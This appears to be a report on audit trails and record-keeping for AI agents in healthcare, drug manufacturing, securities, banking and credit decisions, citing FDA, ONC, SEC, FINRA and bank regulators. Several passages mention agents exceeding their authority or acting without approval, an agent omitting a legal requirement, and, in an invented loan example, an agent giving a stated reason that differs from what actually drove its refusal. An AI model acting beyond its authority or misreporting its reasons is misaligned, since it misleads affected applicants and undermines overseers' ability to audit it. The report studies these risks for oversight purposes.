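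ONC's certification programme has criteria for these logs, which cover the events that software must be able to record, protection against tampering, and audit reports. In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC proposed dropping all the privacy and security criteria. It argued that one certified product cannot secure a whole hospital network, and that some hospitals would rather use a separate audit log across all their systems. As an alternative, it suggested keeping the audit criteria because they could help detect fraud and support civil and criminal investigations. Pennic reports that the final rule kept the core privacy and security requirements. HIPAA's duties apply regardless of the certification criteria.

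In the dosing example, the access log might show that the tool's account read the patient's kidney results at 9.14, and that the doctor opened the chart at 9.16 and ordered the drug at 9.20. This would be useful evidence of the order of events, but it may not show which guideline the agent read. Guidelines contain no patient data, and an agent that reads one on a publisher's website does so outside the system that the HIPAA log is meant to protect.

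### Marking advice that came from AI

Some of the missing information could go into formats that health software already uses. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, maintains a widely used one called FHIR. FHIR has one type of record for security events, such as a user opening a chart, and another for provenance, which draws on the W3C model. HL7 has also worked on ways to mark data that an AI system produced.

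A mark of this kind would show the examiner that the suggested dose came from software, which matters once a doctor has copied it into a note or sent it to another hospital. It would not identify the guideline. Identifying it would require the agent's software to create a provenance record with the guideline's version and passage when it gave the advice, and the hospital to keep a snapshot.

FHIR is likely to become more important in US regulation. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants to rebuild certification around FHIR connections between systems. It hopes developers will combine these with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how applications supply context to language models. This would make it easier for agents to read patient records and outside guidance in the same run. The software could log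 both lookups, but the ability to exchange data does not ensure that anyone records which guideline the agent used.

The examiner would also want to know whether the doctor followed the advice. If the hospital stored the suggested dose, the examiner could compare it with the dose the doctor ordered. A different dose would show that the doctor had not followed the advice, and the feedback record might explain why. A matching dose would be harder to interpret, because the doctor might have chosen it without the advice.

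## The drug maker whose AI agent left out a legal requirement

An agent can apply the wrong version of a rule or miss the rule altogether. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes what may be a missed rule. Purolea, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, told FDA inspectors that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. The inspectors found that it had distributed drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. Purolea replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because the agent never mentioned it.

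According to a note by the law firm DLA Piper, *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time FDA had cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI to meet the agency's manufacturing rules.

### What inspectors found at the plant

The inspectors spent three days at the plant in October 2025. AI accounts for only part of what they found.

| Finding | Provision FDA cited |
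|---|---|
| The plant had insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading door opened manufacturing to the outdoors | Section 501(a)(2)(A) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| The firm released finished batches without testing them for microbes | 21 CFR 211.165(b) |
| It did not test ingredients adequately, and trusted suppliers' test certificates without checking the suppliers' reliability | 21 CFR 211.84(d)(1), (2) and (6) |
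| Its quality unit did not ensure that the firm had procedures and process controls, or that anyone reviewed batch records before release | 21 CFR 211.22(a) and (d), 211.100(a) |
| It did not review the documents that AI had written | 21 CFR 211.22(c) |
| It did not validate its processes before distributing drugs | 21 CFR 211.100 |
| It sold products for shingles and genital herpes without FDA approval | Sections 301(d) and 505(a) of the Act |

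Purolea would probably have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI, because there were insects in its plant. FDA placed its remarks on AI under the failures of the quality unit, the staff with authority to approve or reject procedures, ingredients and batches. It did not say whether the missing microbial tests were also due to a procedure the agent had written. Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but some of its drugs were still on the market and within their expiry dates.

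The finding about suppliers' certificates concerns external knowledge, though it doesn't involve AI. A certificate of analysis gives a supplier's own test results for an ingredient. Drug makers may rely on one, but they must still test the ingredient's identity and check periodically that the supplier's results are reliable. The law therefore already allows a firm to use information from an outside provider once the firm has its own evidence that the provider is trustworthy. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for the documents an AI agent reads, but a firm could apply the same approach to a commercial database of regulations.

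### What FDA demanded of human reviewers

21 CFR 211.22(c) makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The regulation applies whether an employee, a consultant or an AI agent wrote the draft, so FDA did not need a new rule to cite Purolea. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

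In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2026) reports an attorney's view that the letter does not mean FDA opposes AI. The conditions for restarting support this view because they allow the firm to use agents again.

Human review works well for catching a wrong number in a specification but less well for catching an omission, because a reviewer who has never heard of process validation will not notice that a procedure lacks it. Purolea's reply suggests that nobody at the firm had the necessary knowledge. FDA's further advice, to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation and help the firm comply, is more useful here.

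Even experienced reviewers can miss an error that shows only when outputs are compared. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one packaging site had received only low or medium ratings, although some of its deviations deserved a high one. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it scored events low or medium when it did not find familiar words such as "sterile".

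### Four ways the requirement could have gone missing

The claim that the agent never mentioned process validation is Purolea's own account. FDA did not publish the conversation, and it redacted details of the agent, so outsiders cannot tell which product it was or whether it could search for regulations. At least four explanations fit the reply:

- Purolea never asked the agent a question that covered validation.
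- The agent did not look up the requirement, or searched and did not find it.
- The agent read the requirement but left it out of its answer.
- The agent mentioned the requirement and the firm overlooked it.

A full audit trail would help to separate these explanations. An examiner could test the first by reading the firm's questions and the fourth by reading the agent's answers. For the other two, the examiner would need the agent's searches and the text they returned. If the agent worked only from what its model had learned in training, there would be no searches to inspect.

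Suppose the agent searched but missed the rule on process controls. Its log might accurately list twelve documents, all official and current. An examiner who knows drug law would notice that the rule was missing. Someone without that knowledge could not tell from the log, because it also omits thousands of documents that the agent had no reason to read, and nothing in it distinguishes the rule from those.

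### What inspectors already test in electronic records

FDA's long-standing rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, applies when a drug maker keeps its required records electronically, including records that an agent helped write. FDA did not cite Part 11 against Purolea.

Part 11 legally requires an audit trail whenever operators create, change or delete such records. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA inspect and copy it. Under FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, an inspector will also expect a reason for a change.

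If a laboratory result changed from a fail to a pass, an inspector can ask who changed it, when, what the first result was and why the laboratory replaced it. The inspector can also ask for evidence that someone reviewed the audit trail, so a firm with a complete trail could still have a problem if nobody has read it. FDA's guidance recommends reviewing the trail as often as the manufacturing rules require a review of the data, which for batch records means before the firm releases the batch.

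These tests would work reasonably well on an agent that edits records. If an agent raised the permitted number of microbes in a specification, the trail should show the account it used, the time, and the old and new limits. But Part 11 does not expressly require a record of what the agent read beforehand, because opening a regulation does not create, change or delete a drug record. The trail could document the new limit correctly without any sign that the agent had missed the rule on microbial testing.

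### Comparing the sources read with a required list

Inspectors can already find some omissions in drug manufacturing by comparing each batch record with the master production record, which lists every step for making the drug. The batch record shows whether staff carried out each step, so if an operator skips a test, there is a gap where the result should be.

An agent's research needs a similar list. Before the agent starts, the quality unit would name the sources it must consult for that type of task. The software would then compare the list with the sources the agent opened, and hold back the draft if one was missing. A reviewer would also check where the draft meets each requirement. For an invented procedure for making a skin cream, the result might look like this:

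| Required source | Subject | Did the agent open it? | Where the draft covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.84 | Testing of ingredients | Yes | Section 3 |
| 21 CFR 211.165 | Testing of finished batches | Yes | Nowhere |
| 21 CFR 211.100 | Process controls | No | Nowhere |

Comparing sources is enough to show that the agent never opened the rule on process controls. The agent did open the rule on finished batches but left the tests out of the draft, and only the last column shows that mistake. The firm could also give the agent the missing rule and repeat the task to see how much the draft changes.

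Software testing has a method for filling in the last column. *Annex 11*, a draft revision of Europe's rules on computer systems in drug manufacturing, calls for documented links between each system requirement and the tests that check it. It suggests a traceability matrix, a table that matches requirements to tests and makes untested requirements easy to spot. PIC/S, the association of national drug inspectorates behind the draft, intends this for checking a computer system before use, but a quality unit could match legal requirements to the sections of an agent's draft in the same way.

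An expert needs to write the list. Section 211.100 requires written procedures designed to ensure that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity it should have, but it does not contain the words "process validation". FDA explains in separate guidance that the duty to validate follows from this section. An agent could open 211.100, pass the comparison of sources, and still write a procedure without validation. A good list would include the guidance and state plainly that validation is required.

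Letting the agent write its own list would also be a mistake, because it could leave the same rule out of both the list and its work. By its own account, Purolea could not have written a complete list either. A consultant, a trade association or a regulator could supply one, and someone would have to update it when the rules changed. A required list works best for routine tasks with known rules, and offers less protection when a product is new or unusual and even experts are unsure which rules apply.

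### Europe's draft rules on audit trails and AI

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S opened a three-month consultation on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. Neither text is in force. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending final texts of both annexes to the Commission. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) put the publication of Annex 22 in early 2027, and Pharmaceutical Online reported that it was still a consultation draft on 4 November. The software vendor Scilife notes that the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies until a revised text takes effect.

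The revision would make audit trails considerably stricter. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* notes that the 2011 text asks firms only to consider an audit trail, based on risk. The draft makes one mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data, and the system must ask the user for a reason whenever data change. PIC/S would also require that:

- no user can edit the trail, and any change to its settings creates an entry in it;
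- people who did not take part in the work review the trail, normally before the firm releases the batch;
- reviewers look for omissions as well as errors, repeated work and unauthorised changes;
- inspectors can obtain a complete copy that they can search and sort.

The mention of omissions is encouraging, but it refers to changes in critical processes or data, and the draft does not require firms to list the sources a decision should have used. The draft also requires systems to log "all manual user interactions". That phrase describes a person using the system, and it is unclear whether it also covers an agent that changes a record on its own.

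PIC/S's *Annex 22* is much more restrictive about language models. It covers only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Language models fall outside it and "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications", meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, a qualified person must always be responsible for ensuring the model's output suits its purpose.

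Whether Purolea's use would count as critical is debatable. A specification helps determine which batches reach patients, which suggests that it would. But an agent that only writes a specification for an expert to approve has a less direct effect, and the draft does not say how to classify that case.

The ban may not survive in its current form. Industry groups asked EMA to allow language models in critical applications under a risk-based framework. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by its type. EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July. Its *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts, including whether current safeguards adequately protect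 auditability and traceability when generative AI influences decisions.

Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft's tests suit language models badly, so lifting the ban would not be enough to make the draft fit them. For instance, firms must show that a model never saw the test data during training, but they often do not know what a language model was trained on. The draft also relies on methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a result, but Drapeau objects that a language model's explanations come after the fact.

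The draft's record-keeping requirements have a similar limitation. PIC/S asks firms to record which features influenced a model's decisions, but only during testing, and it mentions audit trails only for access to test data. If firms test a model less because a person checks its output, they must keep records of that review, but the draft does not specify what the records should contain. A firm could follow the draft and still be unable to show an inspector which regulations an agent had read before it wrote a procedure.

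## Records that US securities firms and banks must keep

US securities law specifies which records a broker must keep, for how long, and in what kind of storage. The law is written for decisions made by people, and it is unclear how much of an AI agent's work it covers. Banks have no comparable list for their AI systems, only looser guidance on managing models, and that guidance has excluded AI agents since April 2026.

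### What FINRA said about agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that oversees US brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It reports every year on what its staff have seen at firms. The December 2025 edition (FINRA, 2025) added a topic on generative AI, which includes language models, with a page on agents.

FINRA warns that when an agent reasons through a complicated task in many steps, the outcome can be hard to trace or explain, and therefore harder to audit. Agents may also act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or lack the industry knowledge a task needs. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and whether each type of agent needs its own supervisory process.

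The advice on logs comes in a separate passage about monitoring generative AI in general. Firms may want to store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs. The version matters if a firm later wants to repeat a decision. But a log of prompts and outputs can leave out everything the agent fetched in between, as in the gasket example.

FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements and that readers should not infer any from the practices it describes. Firms must still follow the existing rules, which FINRA calls technologically neutral. FINRA Rule 3110, for example, requires a reasonably designed system for supervising the business, whatever tools the firm uses. A broker that stores no prompts does not break a rule just by ignoring the report's advice, but it may break one if the SEC's rules count those prompts as records.

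FINRA has since published its 2027 report, which also covers agents. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

### What counts as a record under Rule 17a-4

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the broker must keep them, and also requires it to keep certain other documents that it sends, receives or signs.

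| Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Ledgers and daily lists of trades | Six years |
| Memorandum of each customer order and of each trade for the firm's own account | Three years |
| Communications sent and received that relate to the firm's business, including internal ones | Three years |
| Bills and written agreements that relate to the firm's business | Three years |

The broker must keep all of these in an easily accessible place for the first two years. Investment advisers follow a separate rule, which requires them to keep communications for five years. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers*, a proposal from the securities industry's trade association, argues that this difference complicates compliance for firms registered as both, and proposes a uniform three-year period.

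Whether a message is a record depends on its subject, not its format, so a text message about a trade counts just as a letter would. Since 2021 the SEC has fined more than 100 firms for failing to keep business messages, many of which staff had sent from their own phones.

### Unalterable storage or an audit trail of changes

The SEC used to require brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. In 2022 it amended the rule to also allow an ordinary system that maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail of each record. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it. The broker must also be able to recreate the original record.

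Unalterable storage suits records that should never change, such as stored prompts, but the audit trail is more practical for records that an agent revises repeatedly, such as draft research notes. If an agent writes a share price into a note at 10.00 and corrects it at 10.05, the trail would preserve both prices. Like the trail FDA requires for electronic drug records, it would not have to show where the agent found the second price. Because the securities requirement refers to an individual, it is also unclear what the trail should show when an agent makes the change.

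Many firms would keep an agent's logs in a vendor's cloud, but Rule 17a-4 requires outside companies that store a broker's records to file a formal undertaking with the regulator. SIFMA wants the SEC to drop this requirement because it deters firms from using secure modern storage and some cloud companies refuse to sign. If an agent's logs are records, a broker will have to agree with its cloud company on the undertaking before using the agent.

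### Whether an agent's intermediate steps are records

Between the request and the final action, an agent may write plans, search queries and summaries, and receive documents from outside. The resulting order or client message is clearly a record, but the status of the earlier material is disputed because Rule 17a-4 does not mention it.

The industry favours a narrow reading of the rules. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA wrote to the SEC's chair that the retention rules were originally meant only for written, formal, client-facing communications about substantive business. SIFMA was addressing communications in general, but under its reading the rules would cover hardly anything an agent reads or writes before it acts. It is also reasonable to compare an agent with a human trader, who may read a newspaper and scribble some figures before placing an order without anyone expecting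 the firm to keep the newspaper.

The text of the rule is broader than SIFMA's account of its purpose, since it expressly includes internal memoranda and communications. If one agent summarises a company's accounts and sends the summary to a second agent that places the order, the summary closely resembles an analyst's memo to a trader, which the firm would have to keep. A data file that a provider sends to the firm also looks like a communication received. The advisers' rule gives some support for this reading. It exempts unsolicited market letters written for the general public, but that exemption would not apply to a dataset an agent buys, because the agent has asked for it.

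FINRA's principle of technological neutrality could support arguments for or against keeping records of an agent's work. It suggests that an agent's memo deserves the same treatment as a person's, but also that an agent's private reasoning deserves no more attention than a trader's. The case for keeping records is strongest for messages between agents and files that a provider delivers, and weakest for reasoning that only the model uses. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) describes the issue as a familiar regulatory problem for companies quickly adopting AI.

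Firms would still need these records in practice if the law changed. Gibson Dunn notes that SIFMA's proposals would keep firms' duty to supervise, and a firm can hardly supervise an agent without knowing what it did.

### An invented example: the trading agent that buys a signal

A broker runs an agent that trades shares for the firm's own account. At 9.31 one morning the agent pays $400 for a signal, which is data meant to help predict a price. The signal is the seller's estimate, based on satellite photographs of a retailer's car parks, that the retailer's sales are 8% above last year's. At 9.40 the agent buys 20,000 of the retailer's shares. At noon the seller corrects its estimate to 2%. The shares fall the following week, and an examiner asks about the trade.

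| What the examiner asks | What the rules clearly require the firm to keep | What else the firm would need |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent buy the signal? | The bill and any written contract | The agent's task and spending limit, its searches, and the other signals it considered |
| Had the firm approved the seller? | Any written contract | A dated approval that names who checked the seller, for which data and for what use |
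| What arrived? | Unsettled; the file may count as a communication received | A snapshot of the 9.31 file, with the delivery time |
| Did the signal affect the trade? | The memorandum of the trade, with its price and time | The agent's other inputs, the model version, and repeat runs without the signal |

The firm might therefore have to keep the $400 bill for three years, but the status of the data it paid for would remain unclear.

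The 2021 App Annie case shows why the seller's approval matters. The data company paid $10 million to settle SEC fraud charges. It had promised app makers that it would aggregate and anonymise their confidential figures before using them in its estimates, but it used the raw figures to improve estimates that it sold to trading firms. A buyer that checked only the accuracy of the estimates would have had no reason to reject them.

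FINRA lists useful practices for supervising vendors, such as checking those that support critical systems and keeping an inventory of their services, including software versions. These practices work well when staff choose the vendors, but an agent that can buy from a seller it has just found could complete the purchase before anyone updates the inventory. The firm could prevent this by having its software check each seller against an approved list before releasing the payment, and log the result.

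The snapshot protects both the firm and the examiner. Without it, anyone who later opened the seller's page would see the corrected 2% and might conclude that the agent had bought the shares on very weak evidence.

The agent might have bought the shares anyway because the price was already rising, so most questions about the quality of the decision depend on how much the signal influenced it. For insider trading, however, awareness can be enough. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person who is aware of important inside information when trading generally counts as trading on the basis of it, even if they would have made the same decision without it. It is unclear how that applies to an agent's awareness, but the firm would be in a weak position if it argued only that the information didn't influence the trade. If the seller had passed on confidential sales figures, the examiner would first want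 to see exactly what the firm received.

### The bank guidance that leaves agents out

If a bank ran the same agent, its examiners would look first to guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions that rely on a model's output. The main guidance from 2011 was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

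The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for less documentation than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 called for enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions, which is close to the test an outside examiner would apply. The new guidance says adequate documentation supports good risk management and can help a bank continue operating and track recommendations and exceptions, but it does not define "adequate".

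SR 26-2 is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Two opinion pieces in *American Banker* disagree about what this means for banks. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left these systems out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, and that existing expectations still apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses how much bankers now have to work out for themselves. Both are partly right, because the footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance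 practices to choose controls for excluded tools.

SR 26-2 covers products from outside companies, including data and complete models. It recommends that banks understand how a vendor's model works, validate it and monitor its accuracy, but acknowledges that the vendor may not share its code, data or method. If the seller of the satellite signal uses a conventional statistical model to estimate the retailer's sales, the guidance covers that model but, because of the exclusion, not the agent that bought the estimate and acted on it. A bank could therefore document its validation of the signal thoroughly without keeping any record of how the agent used it.

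Other obligations continue regardless of SR 26-2. The consultancy Tyche Consulting notes that the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk still governs AI that a bank obtains from a vendor. Laws on particular decisions also still apply, including those on notices to people who are refused credit. Under anti-money-laundering law, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction must keep the report and its supporting documentation for five years. If an agent prepares the report from a customer's payments and a purchased company database, the bank would need to keep the evidence that supports the report. Rule 17a-4 does not clearly require that much for a trade.

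### The promised request for information, and the OCC's framework

When the three agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would invite comments but not set rules. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

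On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, published a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components include data governance, vendor risk, testing, and documentation and auditability.

The OCC recommends judging an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By this standard, a trading agent that uses the bank's money to buy data and then shares would deserve closer control than an agent that writes a summary for a trader.

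Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's suggestions on records. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document which data and systems the agent can access, what it can do and when a person must step in. The bank's governance may cover the quality and lineage of data, including new data that the system creates in prompts, outputs and logs. Following these suggestions would help with the satellite signal, because the bank would have decided in advance whether the agent could buy from new sellers. The law firm notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks, but banks can use it to see what examiners may ask.

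### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will apply a broader guideline, E-23, from 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, so it would very likely cover a bank's trading agent. The bank would have to list the agent in its inventory, assess its risk and review it in proportion to that risk.

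E-23 mostly covers the model over its lifetime rather than each decision it makes. A Canadian examiner could therefore expect a file on the trading agent, but an American examiner relying on SR 26-2 could not. Under either text, the firm might not have a copy of the signal that arrived at 9.31.

### FINOS's four logging tiers

Financial companies have begun to write more detailed advice themselves. FINOS, a foundation where banks and technology companies develop open-source software and standards, publishes a framework for governing AI. One of the framework's controls, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, sets out three levels of logging for agents, plus a level zero with almost no logging.

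| Tier | Suggested use | What the firm records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work that people check, or cases where leaked data is the greater danger | Basic security events, and a written reason for keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Prompts, data sources, times, tool calls and outcomes, in enough detail to reproduce a problem |
| 2 | Customer-facing decisions and regulated activities that need an explanation | Everything in Tier 1, plus the agent's stated reasoning before each tool call |
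| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | Everything in Tier 2, plus full business and risk context, with protection that reveals tampering |

The trading agent would belong in Tier 3. Its log would show the purchase, the seller, the stated reason for buying the signal and, under the detailed guidance, indicators of data quality. FINOS recommends that an outside auditor be able to verify the log without special access to the operator's systems, for example through chained cryptographic fingerprints. This is stricter than Rule 17a-4, which lets the broker run the audit trail itself.

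The tiers do not explicitly require evidence that the firm had approved the seller. The higher tiers also depend heavily on the model's reasoning. FINOS warns that some developers hide part of their models' reasoning, so a firm using such a model cannot fully reach Tier 3, however much it spends. Even complete reasoning would be only the model's own account of its decision.

The first tier may be the most useful for testing whether the satellite signal influenced the decision. If the firm has kept the agent's exact inputs and the model version, it can run the decision again without the signal. A long explanation written at 9.39 does not make that possible. Recording the reasoning as well has other uses, such as showing that the agent misread the signal, but FINOS acknowledges that it significantly increases the cost of running the agent and the amount of data to store.

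### What examiners have found so far

No US regulator appears to have published an examination finding about a firm's records of an AI agent's decisions. FINRA's December 2025 report lists findings from its reviews under many topics, but none under generative AI. The lack of published findings is only weak evidence that firms' records are good, because agents were still new when FINRA wrote the report and bank examination reports are confidential.

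Banking regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

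A survey suggests that many banks would struggle to answer questions about what their AI systems did. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* describes a benchmarking study in which roughly half the banks kept logs, mainly for audits or for investigating problems afterwards. Only one, a specialist European lender, kept and reviewed a complete record of prompts and outputs. The study includes banks outside the United States and covers generative AI in general, so American banks' record-keeping for agents could be better or worse.

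Poor records may also attract less criticism than they once did. In August, OCC (2026) announced, alongside a joint rule with the FDIC, that it would focus supervision on the most significant risks and violations. Under the announcement, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, examiners should give financial risk priority over concerns about documentation. If a bank's trading agent kept no copy of the signal, examiners might therefore say little about it until the agent lost a significant amount of money, and by then nobody could recover the file. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the new limits on criticism because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

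## Credit denials, where the law already requires the data provider and the reasons

US lenders had to explain refusals long before AI, and their duties are the same whether a loan officer, a scoring model or an AI agent makes the decision. If a lender refuses someone credit because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires it to name the company that supplied the report. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for the refusal, meaning the factors that did much to cause it. Neither requires the lender to tell the applicant how well anyone had validated the data.

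### Naming the provider under section 615

A consumer report is a file on a person that a company, known as a consumer reporting agency, compiles and supplies to lenders and others. The best-known agencies are the credit bureaus. Section 615(a) of the FCRA, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies when a lender bases a refusal "in whole or in part" on such a report. The lender must give the applicant:

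- the agency's name, address and telephone number;
- a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it;
- any credit score the lender used, with related details such as the main factors that lowered it;
- notice of the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days, and of the right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete with the agency.

Section 615(b) is much weaker. It covers information from anyone other than an agency, such as a former landlord or a website. The lender has to tell applicants that they can send a written request for the reasons within 60 days. If they do, the lender must disclose the "nature of the information", but it does not have to name the supplier, and the section gives applicants no right to dispute the information.

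Applicants can therefore have different rights over the same facts. In PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), for example, an applicant's rights over a rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. An agent may open records from both consumer reporting agencies and other providers in a single run, so its log would need to show whether each provider counts as a consumer reporting agency.

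### Giving the reasons under Regulation B

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must either give the principal reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

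The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average among all applicants. The invented figures below show that the two methods can produce different reasons.

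| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 12 | 30 | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 28 | 13 | 27 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 25 | 5 | 23 | 3 |

The two methods rank the reasons for denial differently, with payment history first under one and existing debt first under the other. The CFPB accepts both, so even for a simple scorecard the law requires only a reasonable estimate of each factor's influence. The estimate does not extend to the sources behind each factor. If the debt figure combines a credit bureau file with the applicant's own statement, the stated reason will not show which source mattered.

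An agent that weighs documents assigns no points to compare. Under Regulation B, any system that is not statistically derived and sound is "judgmental", which probably includes such an agent. The reasons given for a denial must then relate to factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. It is unclear who that person is when an agent decides. A loan officer who signs the refusal may have relied on the agent's summary, as a clinician in Medicare's pilot might.

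Many lenders could run a scorecard first and an agent second. If an applicant passes the scorecard but the agent refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from the agent's stage, even if the scorecard considered the same factors.

### How well anyone had checked the data

A bureau file may list a late payment exactly as another lender reported it, and the notice does not have to tell the applicant whether or when the bureau checked the entry. The FCRA does regulate checking in some other situations. For example, an agency that gives an employer damaging public records about a job applicant must either notify the applicant or maintain strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date. That duty falls on the agency and does not cover loans.

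The right to dispute an error partly makes up for this. Applicants know their own history and may be the best people to spot a mistake, but they check after the refusal, and only the sources they know about.

### An invented example: the loan and the wrong employer

Someone applies to a bank for a $12,000 car loan and passes the bank's scorecard. The bank's AI agent then reads three sources. The credit bureau file shows one card payment that was 60 days late two years ago. A feed of the applicant's bank transactions shows steady pay and one overdraft. A web search for the applicant's employer finds a local news page about a different company with a similar name, which is about to close its warehouse. The agent refuses the loan and gives "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason.

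| Item | What the notice must include | What the file needs to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau file | The bureau's name and contact details, any score used, and the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors | The report as the bank received it, with its date |
| Transaction feed | The same details for the feed's supplier if the feed is a consumer report; otherwise, the right to ask about the information | The transactions as delivered, the supplier's name, and the bank's reason for treating the feed as it did |
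| News page | The right to ask about the information | A snapshot of the page, and evidence that it concerned the right employer |
| The refusal | The specific principal reasons, or how to request them | The agent's full inputs, the model version, and a test of how much each source mattered |

It is unclear whether the transaction feed counts as a consumer report. Mastercard supplies this kind of financial data, and its *Fair Credit Reporting Act* reproduces the notice that the law requires for users of consumer reports. This suggests that at least some feeds do count.

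Under section 615, the bank has to disclose a source only if it contributed to the refusal. A cautious bank could name every agency whose report the agent opened, which would do little harm. But it could not give every factor the agent saw as a reason, because that list would not identify the principal reasons.

Suppose the bank repeats the decision with one source removed at a time. The agent still refuses the loan without the late payment, but approves it without the news page. The stated reason was therefore false, even though the late payment was real. The agent may have cited the late payment because it is a common reason for refusing credit. Experiments have found that models' stated reasons can differ from what determined their answers.

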